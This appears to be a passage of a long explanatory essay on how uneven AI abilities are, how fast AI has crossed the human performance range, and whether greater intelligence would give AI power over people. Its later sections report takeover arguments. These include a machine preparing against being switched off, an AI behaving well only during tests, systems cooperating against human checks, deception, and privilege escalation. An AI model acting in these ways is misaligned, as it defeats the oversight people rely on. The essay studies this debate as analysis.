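Fable 5.2 is slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra at coding and scores more than twice as high at controlling a robot. Gemini 4 Carbon is better at business workflows, so Fable 5.2 doesn't dominate it. The robot result is also evidence for the deep world, because Anthropic says Fable 5.2's skill extends to tasks it wasn't explicitly trained to do.

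OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is also uneven in its abilities. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they judged it bad at software engineering. The overall ranking could therefore mislead a company looking for a programmer.

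Benchmarks may also overstate how useful a model is at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard for the institute's employees. The result may partly reflect Epoch AI's high standards, but if benchmarks and office work drew equally on the same ability, the models with the highest general scores should have had the least trouble.

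According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". "Jagged" is the usual word for ability that is far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others.

An AI system's abilities can be uneven even within a single game. By 2022 the best Go programs had been far stronger than any human for several years. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues then trained a program to find weaknesses in one of them, KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, a threat that KataGo failed to detect. In 2023 an amateur player, Kellin Pelrine, learned this strategy and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play.

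Ordinary amateurs could beat the attacking program, but it could beat KataGo, which could beat the best professionals. Ratings can't represent this circle, because a program rated above KataGo should also beat the people KataGo beats. Chess ratings and their equivalents in Go work well for opponents who play in ordinary ways, but they don't measure how a player does against an opponent who has studied that player's blind spots.

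However, weak spots may not last long. Defences against the ring trick proved hard to build, but on many benchmarks the gaps have closed within a year. Although a model's low score on a task is good evidence that its abilities are uneven now, it is poor evidence that models will keep failing at it.

### One line for people, animals and machines

People, primates and AI models can each have a general factor without it being the same factor in each. A general factor summarizes how members of one group differ from each other, so it gives no scale for comparing members of different groups. Clothing sizes have the same limitation. Dog coats come in small, medium and large, as people's shirts do, because longer dogs tend to be broader, but a large dog still can't wear a small person's shirt.

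In 2010, Herrmann's team examined which task scores rose together in children and which rose together in chimpanzees. Spatial tasks formed a similar factor in both species. The chimpanzees' other scores fitted one further factor, while the children's needed two, one for physical tasks and one for social tasks. If abilities group differently in two closely related species that took the same tests, there is little reason to expect them to group in the same way in people and language models.

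People and AI models can take many of the same tests, and results from 2025 show why a single number wouldn't describe the intelligence of both. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions on which skilled people from other fields averaged 34%, even with access to the web. GPT-5 scored about 86% on the hardest part of GPQA. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in Chollet's series, ordinary people averaged about 60% and GPT-5 scored about 10%.

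The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index gives whoever has the higher capability a higher expected score on every benchmark. But GPT-5 beats the ordinary person on GPQA and loses to them on the puzzles, by gaps much too large to be noise, so we need at least two numbers to describe their abilities. By December 2025 another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, had passed 50% on the puzzles. Such progress can remove the contradiction, since a model that wins on both tests can be ranked above the person, but how far above would still depend on which test we used.

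A factor based on differences within one group also leaves out whatever the whole group shares. Every large language model has learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. This hardly affects comparisons among the models, but it greatly affects comparisons with people. Similarly, chimpanzees may differ in how well they use a stick, but we couldn't learn what language adds by studying those differences.

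The common factor among AI models is more useful for predicting dominance than for measuring distance. In the deep world, an improvement that raised a model's strongest abilities would also raise its weakest, and eventually even the weakest might pass the human level. The model would then be better than people in the sense that Felten described, and nobody would need a scale that included both to show it. The same could happen in the contingent world, but developers would have to pay for each ability separately. Abilities that few customers wanted could stay below the human level long after the others had passed it.

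## How wide the human range is and how quickly AI has crossed it

AI can pass the human level in one ability years before another, so researchers have to measure how long it takes to cross the human range separately for each task. Many readers took Yudkowsky's drawing of the village idiot and Einstein as a forecast that AI would go from the level of a dull person to that of a brilliant one almost at once. Bostrom explicitly made that forecast, and there are now enough records of individual tasks to test it.

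### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts (2020) collected such records for four games and one test of vision. For each task, its researchers looked for the year a program first matched a human beginner and the year one reached the top human level.

| Task | Beginner level | Top level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
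| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38, and at least 33 |
| StarCraft (a video game of strategy) | 1998 | 2018, high professional level | about 20 |
| Classifying images | 2012, untrained human level | 2015, trained human level | 3 |

This method needs the dates when AI reached two human milestones, but it doesn't need a unit of ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can tell a big leap in AI from a small one without an interval scale of capability, and that no good one exists. That is a problem for claims that progress sped up halfway through the human range, but not for the claim that AI took 49 years to cross the whole range.

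The result does depend on the choice of milestones. AI Impacts, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), puts a beginner at an Elo rating of 800 and uses 1957 as the starting date, because a chart in a book by Moravec shows a program at about that level then. Moravec seems to have given no source. Another chart has a machine above 1,000 in about 1950, but AI Impacts chose the later date partly to avoid exaggerating the human range. The end date is 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902 and passed the highest human rating. Ending in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match, would give 40 years instead of 49. Changing the starting level matters even more. Programs gained an average of 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, and at that pace, going from an average player's rating of 1,500 to the top would take only about 33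 years.

Chess ratings also provide a check on the spacing in the drawing. Magnus Carlsen's record rating of 2,882 is 2,082 points above a beginner's, while the best program in July 2020, rated 3,558, was 676 points above his record. The human range was therefore about three times as wide as the machine's lead over the best human. This comparison is rough because programs get their ratings mostly by playing other programs. Programs kept improving at much the same rate as they passed the champion, gaining about 47 points a year after 2006.

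The gap between a chess beginner and a champion, however, includes years of practice as well as any difference in talent. Einstein would have been a beginner too when he learned the rules, so a beginner isn't equivalent to a village idiot. A wide range of chess skill therefore doesn't show that human brains differ widely. It still counts against a forecast that AI will cross the human range quickly, because a machine has to cover the whole gap, whatever its cause.

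AI took between 30 and 49 years to cross the human range in Go. The crossing ended in 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, but its starting date is uncertain. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) takes a beginner to be 30 kyu, the lowest rank, but early programs had no ranks because they didn't play in human tournaments. The first program dates from 1968, and estimates by David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, suggest that programs were better than beginners by 1987, so the crossing probably began between those years.

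AI's progress at Go looks much faster when measured from a later start. Scott Alexander once used Go as evidence for a sudden crossing, in an FAQ that he quotes on Slate Star Codex. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and the following March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, four games to one. By that count, AI went from the weakest professional to the best in six months. Counting from 1997, when the leading program beat an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start, it took 19 years to reach the same point. Alexander changed his view when he saw Grace's longer records.

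The starting dates for draughts and StarCraft are no firmer. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) bases its starting date on a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956. Part of the evidence that it played as well as a beginner is that IBM's share price rose fifteen points after shareholders saw it. The end date is 1994, although the program Chinook never beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley. They drew six games that year before Tinsley withdrew with cancer.

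For StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) dates the start of the 20-year span to 1998, based on private discussions with people who write programs for the game. In 2018 Google DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional at the sequel, StarCraft II. Many observers complained that it won by giving commands faster and more accurately than any human could, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks they were mostly right. AI had therefore reached a high professional level by the end of the 20 years, but it may not have been a better strategist than the best people.

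Image classification is the exception on the list. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) uses a test that allows five guesses at the category of each picture. Five untrained people got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. A program beat that median in 2012 with 84.7%, and another reached 95.5% in 2015, slightly better than the 94.9% scored by the more accurate of two people who had practised on a few hundred images.

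If the best of the five volunteers had set the beginner's standard, the 2012 program would have fallen short of it, and the crossing would have taken less than three years. But hardly anyone practises this task, and if people trained at it for as long as grandmasters train at chess, the top human score would probably be higher and the crossing would probably have taken longer.

Progress on images also followed the drawing more closely than progress in chess did. Programs took more than 14 years to reach the untrained human level and then three more to reach the trained level. In chess, the first complete program may already have played like a beginner, so nearly all the progress since has been within the human range or above it.

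### Why the human range might be wide

Grace suggested that harmful mutations could explain much of the variation among people. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each child is born with one new mutation that harms thinking, and natural selection removes 1% of all such mutations in each generation. The average person will end up carrying about 100 of them, because at that number removals balance new mutations. If chance alone determines how many each person carries, the standard deviation is 10, so a few people will have as few as 70 and a few as many as 130. That spread would be the same whether the undamaged design took one million years to evolve or a hundred million.

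A reader suggested to Grace that computers might quickly become better examples of the design they already have, as a broken rocket car does when someone repairs it. She replied that this would be strange in a field where people put in so much effort. The best AI at any time is the best that developers have managed to build, and they are unlikely to have an excellent design but only broken copies of it.

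Alexander likes the mutation theory but thinks it leaves too much unexplained. A mouse still seems much further from an average person than the average person is from Einstein, so it is puzzling that machines would take decades to cover the shorter distance. He considers several other explanations.

One possible explanation is that brains do chess and arithmetic on hardware that evolved for something else. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks. It manages only a few operations a second, however fast the computer is. People may play chess in much the same way, and the worst players may use hardly any of the brain's power. That would fit the contrast between chess and recognizing images, which evolution did equip people to do. But driving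 also draws on built-in skills, and Alexander's impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst and best human drivers.

He also suggests that a machine with uneven abilities could look human on average for years. A self-driving car, for example, never gets lost but copes badly with ice. Alexander found it suspicious that the average so often falls within the human range. One of his readers had a good answer, which is that people hold contests against machines only when both sides have a chance, so they don't hold them for tasks like spreadsheets.

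This is also a reason to be cautious about AI Impacts' list, because tasks where machines crossed the human range quickly are less likely to have a long record of matches. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, reports that machines took about two decades to cross the range in backgammon, and that the clearest cases of crossing it in years rather than decades are easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic.

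Alexander's boldest idea is that the drawing is wrong and people really are spread out in intelligence. He invents a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If an AI project reached the chimpanzee's level in five years and kept gaining four points a year, it would match the village idiot after 12.5 years, the average person after 25 and Einstein after 50. Getting from the village idiot to Einstein would take 37.5 of those 50 years. If the village idiot scored 190, it would take only two and a half.

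Alexander chose the numbers to fit the slow crossings, so the numbers can't also be evidence for those crossings. He admits that his other evidence is weak. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees range from 275 to 500. The largest human brain in the sample was 450 cubic centimetres bigger than the smallest, which was 550 bigger than the largest chimpanzee brain. He thinks volume probably understates human variation, because most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient without making it smaller.

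A wide human range would be only partly reassuring. If evolution moved our ancestors so far beyond chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. Alexander compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen, but notes that chess engines and self-driving cars had not followed this pattern.

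Chess programs may have improved slowly because of the method they used. A reader of Alexander's post notes that early programs examined every sequence of moves to a certain depth. If each position allows 30 moves, looking one move further takes 30 times as much computing power, or about five doublings, so even exponential growth in hardware brought only steady improvement.

Grace estimates that each doubling of hardware adds 30 to 60 points to a chess program's rating, and that doubling the size of a human brain might add about 300. The brain estimate relies on a correlation of about 1/3 between brain size and intelligence. Doubling brain size is an increase of about seven standard deviations, so it would correspond to roughly two standard deviations of intelligence. Grace then assumes that intelligence accounts for about half of the variation in chess, where a standard deviation is about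 300 points. A program would need 42 doublings to gain 2,100 points at 50 points per doubling, but seven at 300. The estimate is shaky at every step, and Grace calls the correlations problematic. Still, it shows how a general AI could cross the human range much faster than chess programs did, if it improved with size as brains might.

### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2025

In 2025 a user of the social network X wrote that the chart showing a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that AI had covered that distance in less than 7% of its 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He also said he had won the one clear bet his peers made against him on the matter.

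Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years, which is short compared with the history of AI. That reasonably supports the drawing's proportions, but it gives little support to the timing Yudkowsky used to have in mind. He had once said that by a "fast" rise in AI's capability he meant one taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Alexander had illustrated the same idea with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February.

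Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research and used to work at MIRI, called the claim about the village idiot and Einstein the most obvious way Yudkowsky and his colleagues had been wrong about AI. He complained that they had never publicly reckoned with it. He had understood them to mean that AI would go from being nearly useless for intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. He thought many of their other predictions made sense only on that assumption.

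This puzzled another participant, who had read the essay as claiming only that we can infer little from the differences between familiar minds about how much smarter a mind could be. On that reading, no recent evidence counts against Yudkowsky. Shlegeris agreed that he had been sloppy, but Yudkowsky then said that Shlegeris had understood him correctly. He said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and he hadn't thought either of them was discussing the space above Einstein.

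The drawing has no time axis, so it can still show how much room there is above human intelligence, but its author has given up the forecast that many people drew from it. A defender thought the drawing had also held up because the best AI models and the weaker ones have broadly similar architectures and training, and differ by adjustments, as Yudkowsky said of Einstein and the village idiot. If that is right, it undermines the premise that developers need little work to get from one such mind to the other, because the adjustments have taken them years.

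Some participants blamed the delay on the way language models learn. Early in training, a model learns by imitating human writing, which takes it from random numbers to something close to human ability within months. The internet has a vast supply of text by ordinary people but very little by people like Einstein, so imitation alone doesn't take a model much further. After that, each gain requires new research. On this view, AI would still pass quickly through the human range if it used a method that didn't depend on human examples.

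The explanation seems right about why models reached the human level so quickly. It also seems to predict that progress from one model to the next would then slow down, but one critic replied that the usual measures showed no slowdown. The proponent answered that later progress should be compared with the earlier period, when a single training run covered the whole distance up to the human level. That difference is real, but it doesn't establish how slow the later progress is.

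One participant also suggested that models make up for mediocre intelligence with an enormous amount of knowledge. A person gets much better at chess from 1,000 games, while a program may need far more. Another participant objected that developers have hardly tried to make game programs learn from fewer games, because it costs so little to let them play against themselves.

### From one hour to 27

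METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known record of progress since language models reached the human level. Its researchers pay skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long each task takes. A model then attempts each task six times, and the researchers fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them.

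*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best model's horizon was about an hour. The horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019 (METR, 2026). In August 2025, GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

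Individual figures are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. Her January prediction turned out to be close to November's figure, although the change of tasks makes the comparison inexact.

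A working year is about 2,000 hours, so going from hour-long tasks to year-long ones takes about 11 doublings in task length. If each doubling took seven months, this would take about six and a half years. If each took 3.6 months, it would take a little over three years. At either pace, AI would be in the human range for much longer than a few moments but much less than half a century.

However, these tasks are tidier than most work because they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment from the same update. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

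Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's benchmark with data from inside AI companies. By Naam's adjusted figures, AI succeeds 80% of the time at real research tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the benchmark are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Naam also finds that the horizon at OpenAI has been growing much more slowly than those estimates imply.

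The gap looks smaller at lower levels of reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives a success rate of 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the October rate was 35%. That is higher than the March rate on tasks half as long, so the length of task that agents could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that AI can do a day's research unsupervised, but they don't show that progress has stalled.

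### Days, years or decades

AI has now crossed the human range more completely in mathematics than on any benchmark. In the summer of 2025, two language-model systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result followed on 8 September 2026, and its faster method of matrix multiplication came less than a month later. In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000.

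If AI reached the village idiot's level with GPT-4o in May 2024, as Yudkowsky suggested, it took about two and a half years to go from there to solving problems that had defeated the best mathematicians for generations. Counting from 2020, when a model could already write passable prose, gives about six years. People contributed to some of these results, so the end point isn't quite a machine working alone.

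Chess, Go and draughts gave good support to forecasts that AI would take decades to cross the human range, but extending those forecasts to language models in 2020 would have been badly wrong for mathematics. No task on AI Impacts' list supports forecasts of a crossing within days, and neither do the language models. AI also hasn't finished crossing the human range as a whole, since it is still worse than people at some kinds of judgment. Grace expected something like this in 2015, when she argued that AI crossing the range in many narrow skills at different times wouldn't add up to a sudden change in general ability.

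All of these crossings took place while people did most of the research, but that is changing. METR concluded in a report of 5 November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. It also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, who expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, and Cotra, who says that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

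Such forecasts predict much shorter crossings than the past record would suggest, but mostly still ones that take months. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would go from 27 hours to a working year in about 22 months. At twice that pace it would take 11 months, though the 3.6-month figure may already include part of the speed-up. For the same increase to take five days, AI would have to progress more than a hundred times as fast as it does now.

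## Whether a gap in intelligence would be a gap in power

An AI could become better than people at every task and still do what they tell it. Most writers who compare us with gorillas, chickens or ants think it wouldn't have to obey us. Besides a gap in intelligence, their argument requires the claim that the more intelligent party ends up with the power.

### Gorillas, chickens and ants

Stuart Russell calls his version the gorilla problem. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of the gorilla accidentally started the line that led to people, and he asks how gorillas feel about that. A gorilla is much stronger than a person, yet gorillas survive only where people leave them room. Mountain gorilla numbers have grown in recent decades only because people decided to protect them.

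In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) reasons from human power over other species, as Bostrom did. He concludes that people will have to keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. By power he means the ability to get what one wants whatever others want or do. In his account, developers give a very capable machine a fixed goal that leaves out something people care about, and the machine pursues it anyway, without needing consciousness or a wish to rule. Alan Turing had reached the same conclusion in a 1951 lecture, saying that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control.

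Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* argues that people couldn't rely on being able to switch off a superintelligent machine. A machine can't achieve any goal once it is off, he reasons, so a sufficiently intelligent one will have prepared for the attempt. He compares the suggestion that we could just switch it off to telling someone to beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. That advice is correct, but it doesn't help a player who can't work out which squares those are.

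If the gap is as wide as in Hinton's comparison with chickens, people's safety depends on what the AI wants. In Yudkowsky's example, builders put a skyscraper on top of an ants' nest because they want the site, not because they hate the ants, and they may not know the ants are there. An AI with a use for the land, energy or materials people need could likewise destroy people without ill will.

An AI wouldn't have to be better than people at everything for this to happen, just as a squirrel's memory for acorns doesn't protect it from us. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points out that the chess program understands some positions less well than people do but still beats them. Russell makes a similar point against Kevin Kelly, using the example of chimpanzees, whose short-term memory is supposedly better than ours.

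The strongest version of the argument assumes that people's power came from their intelligence and that AI would have aims that conflict with ours. The comparison with animals gives no evidence about AI's aims. The argument doesn't require AI to be malicious or better than people at everything.

### AI as one more tool

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, deny that it was. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they redraw the familiar picture of species rising along a line of intelligence and find two faults in it. The first is Kelly's complaint that intelligence has no single measure across species. The second, which they consider more important, is that the line shows intelligence rather than power, the property they think matters about AI. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment.

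Narayanan and Kapoor's own drawing shows technology raising human power over time. People today differ little in biology from their prehistoric ancestors, but better knowledge and tools, and large organizations such as governments, have made them able to alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that modern humans are, in a sense, already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

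They see AI as another such tool, and not as more intelligent in any useful sense than people who are using it. They accept that its capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. They also accept that chess is an exception, because a person using a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it recommends. But chess rewards fast calculation, and they think few real tasks reward it as much. Where speed is essential, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people keep control of the whole system.

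Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the lowest error rate these tasks allow. For example, if a candidate has a 60% chance of winning, even a perfect forecaster who picks that candidate has a 40% chance of being wrong.

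Scott Alexander objected that evolution on the African savannah never selected for the best possible forecasting score, so it would be odd if people had reached that score. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) replies that the limit they meant was not biological. Better polling and training improve human forecasts, and AI can help with both. Forecasting also takes little computation, so they expect a machine's speed to help much less than it does in chess. This answers Alexander's point about the savannah, but it doesn't show that trained teams are already near the limit, which only a long series of contests between such teams and AI could show.

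Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of losing control as a chain with two links. Rising capability gives AI systems power, and their power then leads to a loss of human control. People who worry about superintelligence mostly assume that nobody can break the first link, so they try to make powerful systems want what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor would break the first link by keeping capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Their methods come largely from existing engineering:

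- Auditors test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards.
- Monitoring software alerts a person when the system behaves unexpectedly.
- Circuit breakers stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.
- The rule of "least privilege" gives it only the access that its task requires.
- Designers make its actions reversible where they can.

They predict that more and more human work will consist of this kind of control, and that companies will pay for it because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. In their guide, they add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

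That is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a clever enough mind automatically has power. The brightest person in a country may have no money, no office and no followers. But Narayanan and Kapoor use "power" differently from Russell. When two hostile armies both get rifles, each can do more damage than before, so each has more power in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Neither has more power in Russell's sense, because neither has become better at imposing its will on the other. Losing control depends on who gets their way when aims conflict, so Russell's definition is the one that fits the dispute.

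On that definition, the argument about tools depends on whose aims the AI serves. If it does what its user wants, its abilities add to the user's power, and if it pursues something else, they work against the user. Calling AI a tool assumes that it does what its user wants, which Russell denies. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, makes a related objection. AI's effects on society may well arrive gradually, as electricity's did, but this doesn't show that AI is the same kind of thing as electricity.

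A capable AI can also weaken the barriers meant to contain it. Genewein and colleagues mention runs in which AI autonomously found and confirmed nearly a thousand privilege-escalation flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Such flaws let a program with limited access gain more, which defeats a rule of least privilege. The AI also drafted repairs for them. Whether such a system makes people safer depends on who uses it first and whether it reports what it finds.

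It may also become hard to say what people contribute. Genewein and colleagues consider but reject a definition by which an AI counts as superintelligent once it does as well alone as with help from a large group of people. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that chess has roughly reached that point. If running a company reached it too, "people acting with the help of AI" would mean people approving decisions they couldn't improve. They would still have a role because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, someone has to say which results are worth having. Shareholders who don't understand the business they own are in a similar position. They have real power, but they depend heavily on honest managers.

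The economist Glen Weyl regards corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligences because they can do things that individuals can't, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025). People keep some control over companies through laws, markets and elections, so being outperformed doesn't necessarily make people powerless. But a company consists of people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. A company staffed by copies of one AI might lack these checks.

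### What the human lead is made of

Research on culture supports much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the past. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich illustrates this with explorers who died in places where other people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of supplies in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people made flour from a fern called nardoo, and the explorers copied them but probably left out steps that make it safe to eat. They grew weaker even though they ate plenty of it. Burke and Wills died, while King lived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers lacked knowledge that the Yandruwandha had inherited, though they were no less intelligent.

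Chimpanzees pass on much less of this kind of knowledge. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children aged three and four a puzzle box with three stages, each giving a better reward than the one before. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached the last stage within two and a half hours. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it, after more than 30 hours, and none of the monkeys did. The children taught and copied one another and shared their rewards, which the chimpanzees and monkeys hardly ever did.

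Culture can't replace a better brain, though. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home as if she were their daughter. After years of training she could say about four words. She was surrounded by human culture but could use little of it. Prehistoric people, by contrast, had brains like ours but had inherited far less knowledge. Modern human power depends on both the brain and the inherited knowledge, so it makes little sense to ask what share of it comes from each.

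The history of people and gorillas also shows that power can lag far behind intelligence. Fifty thousand years ago, people had roughly the brains they have now, but most gorillas would never have met a person. If people were already much more intelligent than gorillas but not yet much more powerful, a gap in intelligence can't be enough by itself to produce a gap in power. However, people may have wiped out some species with only stone tools. Many of the large animals of Australia and the Americas disappeared within several thousand years of people's arrival, although researchers disagree about how much the climate contributed.

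An AI wouldn't necessarily face the same delay. People had to build up their knowledge by talking and imitating, and until a few thousand years ago they couldn't write anything down. An AI starts with most of what people have written. Genewein and colleagues also think that the cultural evolution of AI systems could eventually be much faster than ours, because copies can share what they learn without first putting it into words. So the importance of culture is a reason to doubt that a brilliant mind would be powerful from its first day, but it gives little reason to expect that an AI would take as long to become powerful as our ancestors did.

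An AI can't download factories, laboratories or armies. It would have to build them, seize them or persuade people to hand them over. At present, companies are quite willing to give AI systems access to their computers and accounts.

### Einstein's cat

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski thinks persuasion would be harder than it sounds. In his 2016 talk *The Idea That Eats Smart People*, he asks how Stephen Hawking would get his cat into a cat carrier. Hawking could study feline psychology for years and still be unable to persuade an unwilling cat to get in. Cegłowski admits that the example may seem unfair because Hawking was disabled, but he replies that an AI on a server would have no body. He then considers Einstein, who could grab the cat but would have to rely on force, which the cat might successfully resist.

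His last example is the Emu War. In 1932 the Australian army sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were destroying crops. The birds split into small groups and kept out of range, and the soldiers gave up.

These stories show that a huge gap in intelligence doesn't guarantee success at a particular task on a particular day. They are less reassuring over a longer period, because the more intelligent side can try other methods. Einstein could get the cat into the carrier by leaving food inside, shutting the door of the room and waiting, or he could ask a vet for a sedative. He also decides where the cat lives, what it eats and whether it has kittens, without needing its obedience. The government later paid farmers a bounty for each emu, and they claimed 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934. The army's defeat mainly shows that the first method was poor and that nobody cared enough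 about killing the emus to spend much on it.

Hawking also couldn't reason with a cat, because cats have no language, whereas an AI can try to persuade people. Cegłowski suggests that an AI far above us might likewise be unable to think like a human, but today's systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can already talk to people about almost anything. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion concerns how well this works on people with something to lose.

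### How our position differs from a gorilla's

Gorillas did nothing to bring people about. Taipei Times (2024) notes that people, by contrast, would be creating their rival on purpose. That is one of several differences, and some of them make our position worse:

| Difference from the gorillas' case | Whom it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People design and train AI, and try to choose its aims. | People, if the training works | Gorillas had no influence over what people wanted. Russell doubts that anyone can specify a goal completely. |
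| People can test an AI, examine its internal workings and restore an earlier version. | People | Gorillas could do nothing like this to us. A capable AI might behave well only during tests. |
| People can see the danger coming. | People | They can pass laws, slow down or stop, though only if enough of them agree. |
| AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. | People, for now | The advantage shrinks as machines take over this work. |
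| People can use one AI to check another. | People, unless the systems cooperate | Gorillas never had some humans on their side against the rest until conservation began. |
| People and AI can talk. | Either side | They can negotiate, but an AI can also deceive and manipulate. |
| AI learns from human writing. | AI | Early humans knew far less about gorillas than a language model knows about us. |
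| Operators can copy an AI and run it faster. | AI | People needed many generations to become numerous. |
| People earn money by giving AI more access. | AI | No gorilla gained anything by handing its forest to humans. |

People have substantial advantages, and the first two have no counterpart in any of the animal comparisons. Gorillas never trained humans as people train AI, so the claim that we will be to AI simply as gorillas are to us is incomplete. But these advantages help only if people use them, and most are greatest before an AI becomes powerful. One can therefore reject the gorilla comparison as a forecast and still accept it as a description of what might happen if people waste that period.

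### Giving away a rook

If intelligence can make up for a lack of resources, it should be possible to measure how much. Chess players traditionally do this with "odds" games, in which the stronger side starts without one of its pieces.

The first results suggested that an ordinary player with a big enough advantage in material could beat a superhuman chess program. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, an amateur with a rating of about 1,100 played Stockfish and won 2% of the games when Stockfish started without a rook, about half when it started without its two bishops, and 90% when it started without its queen.

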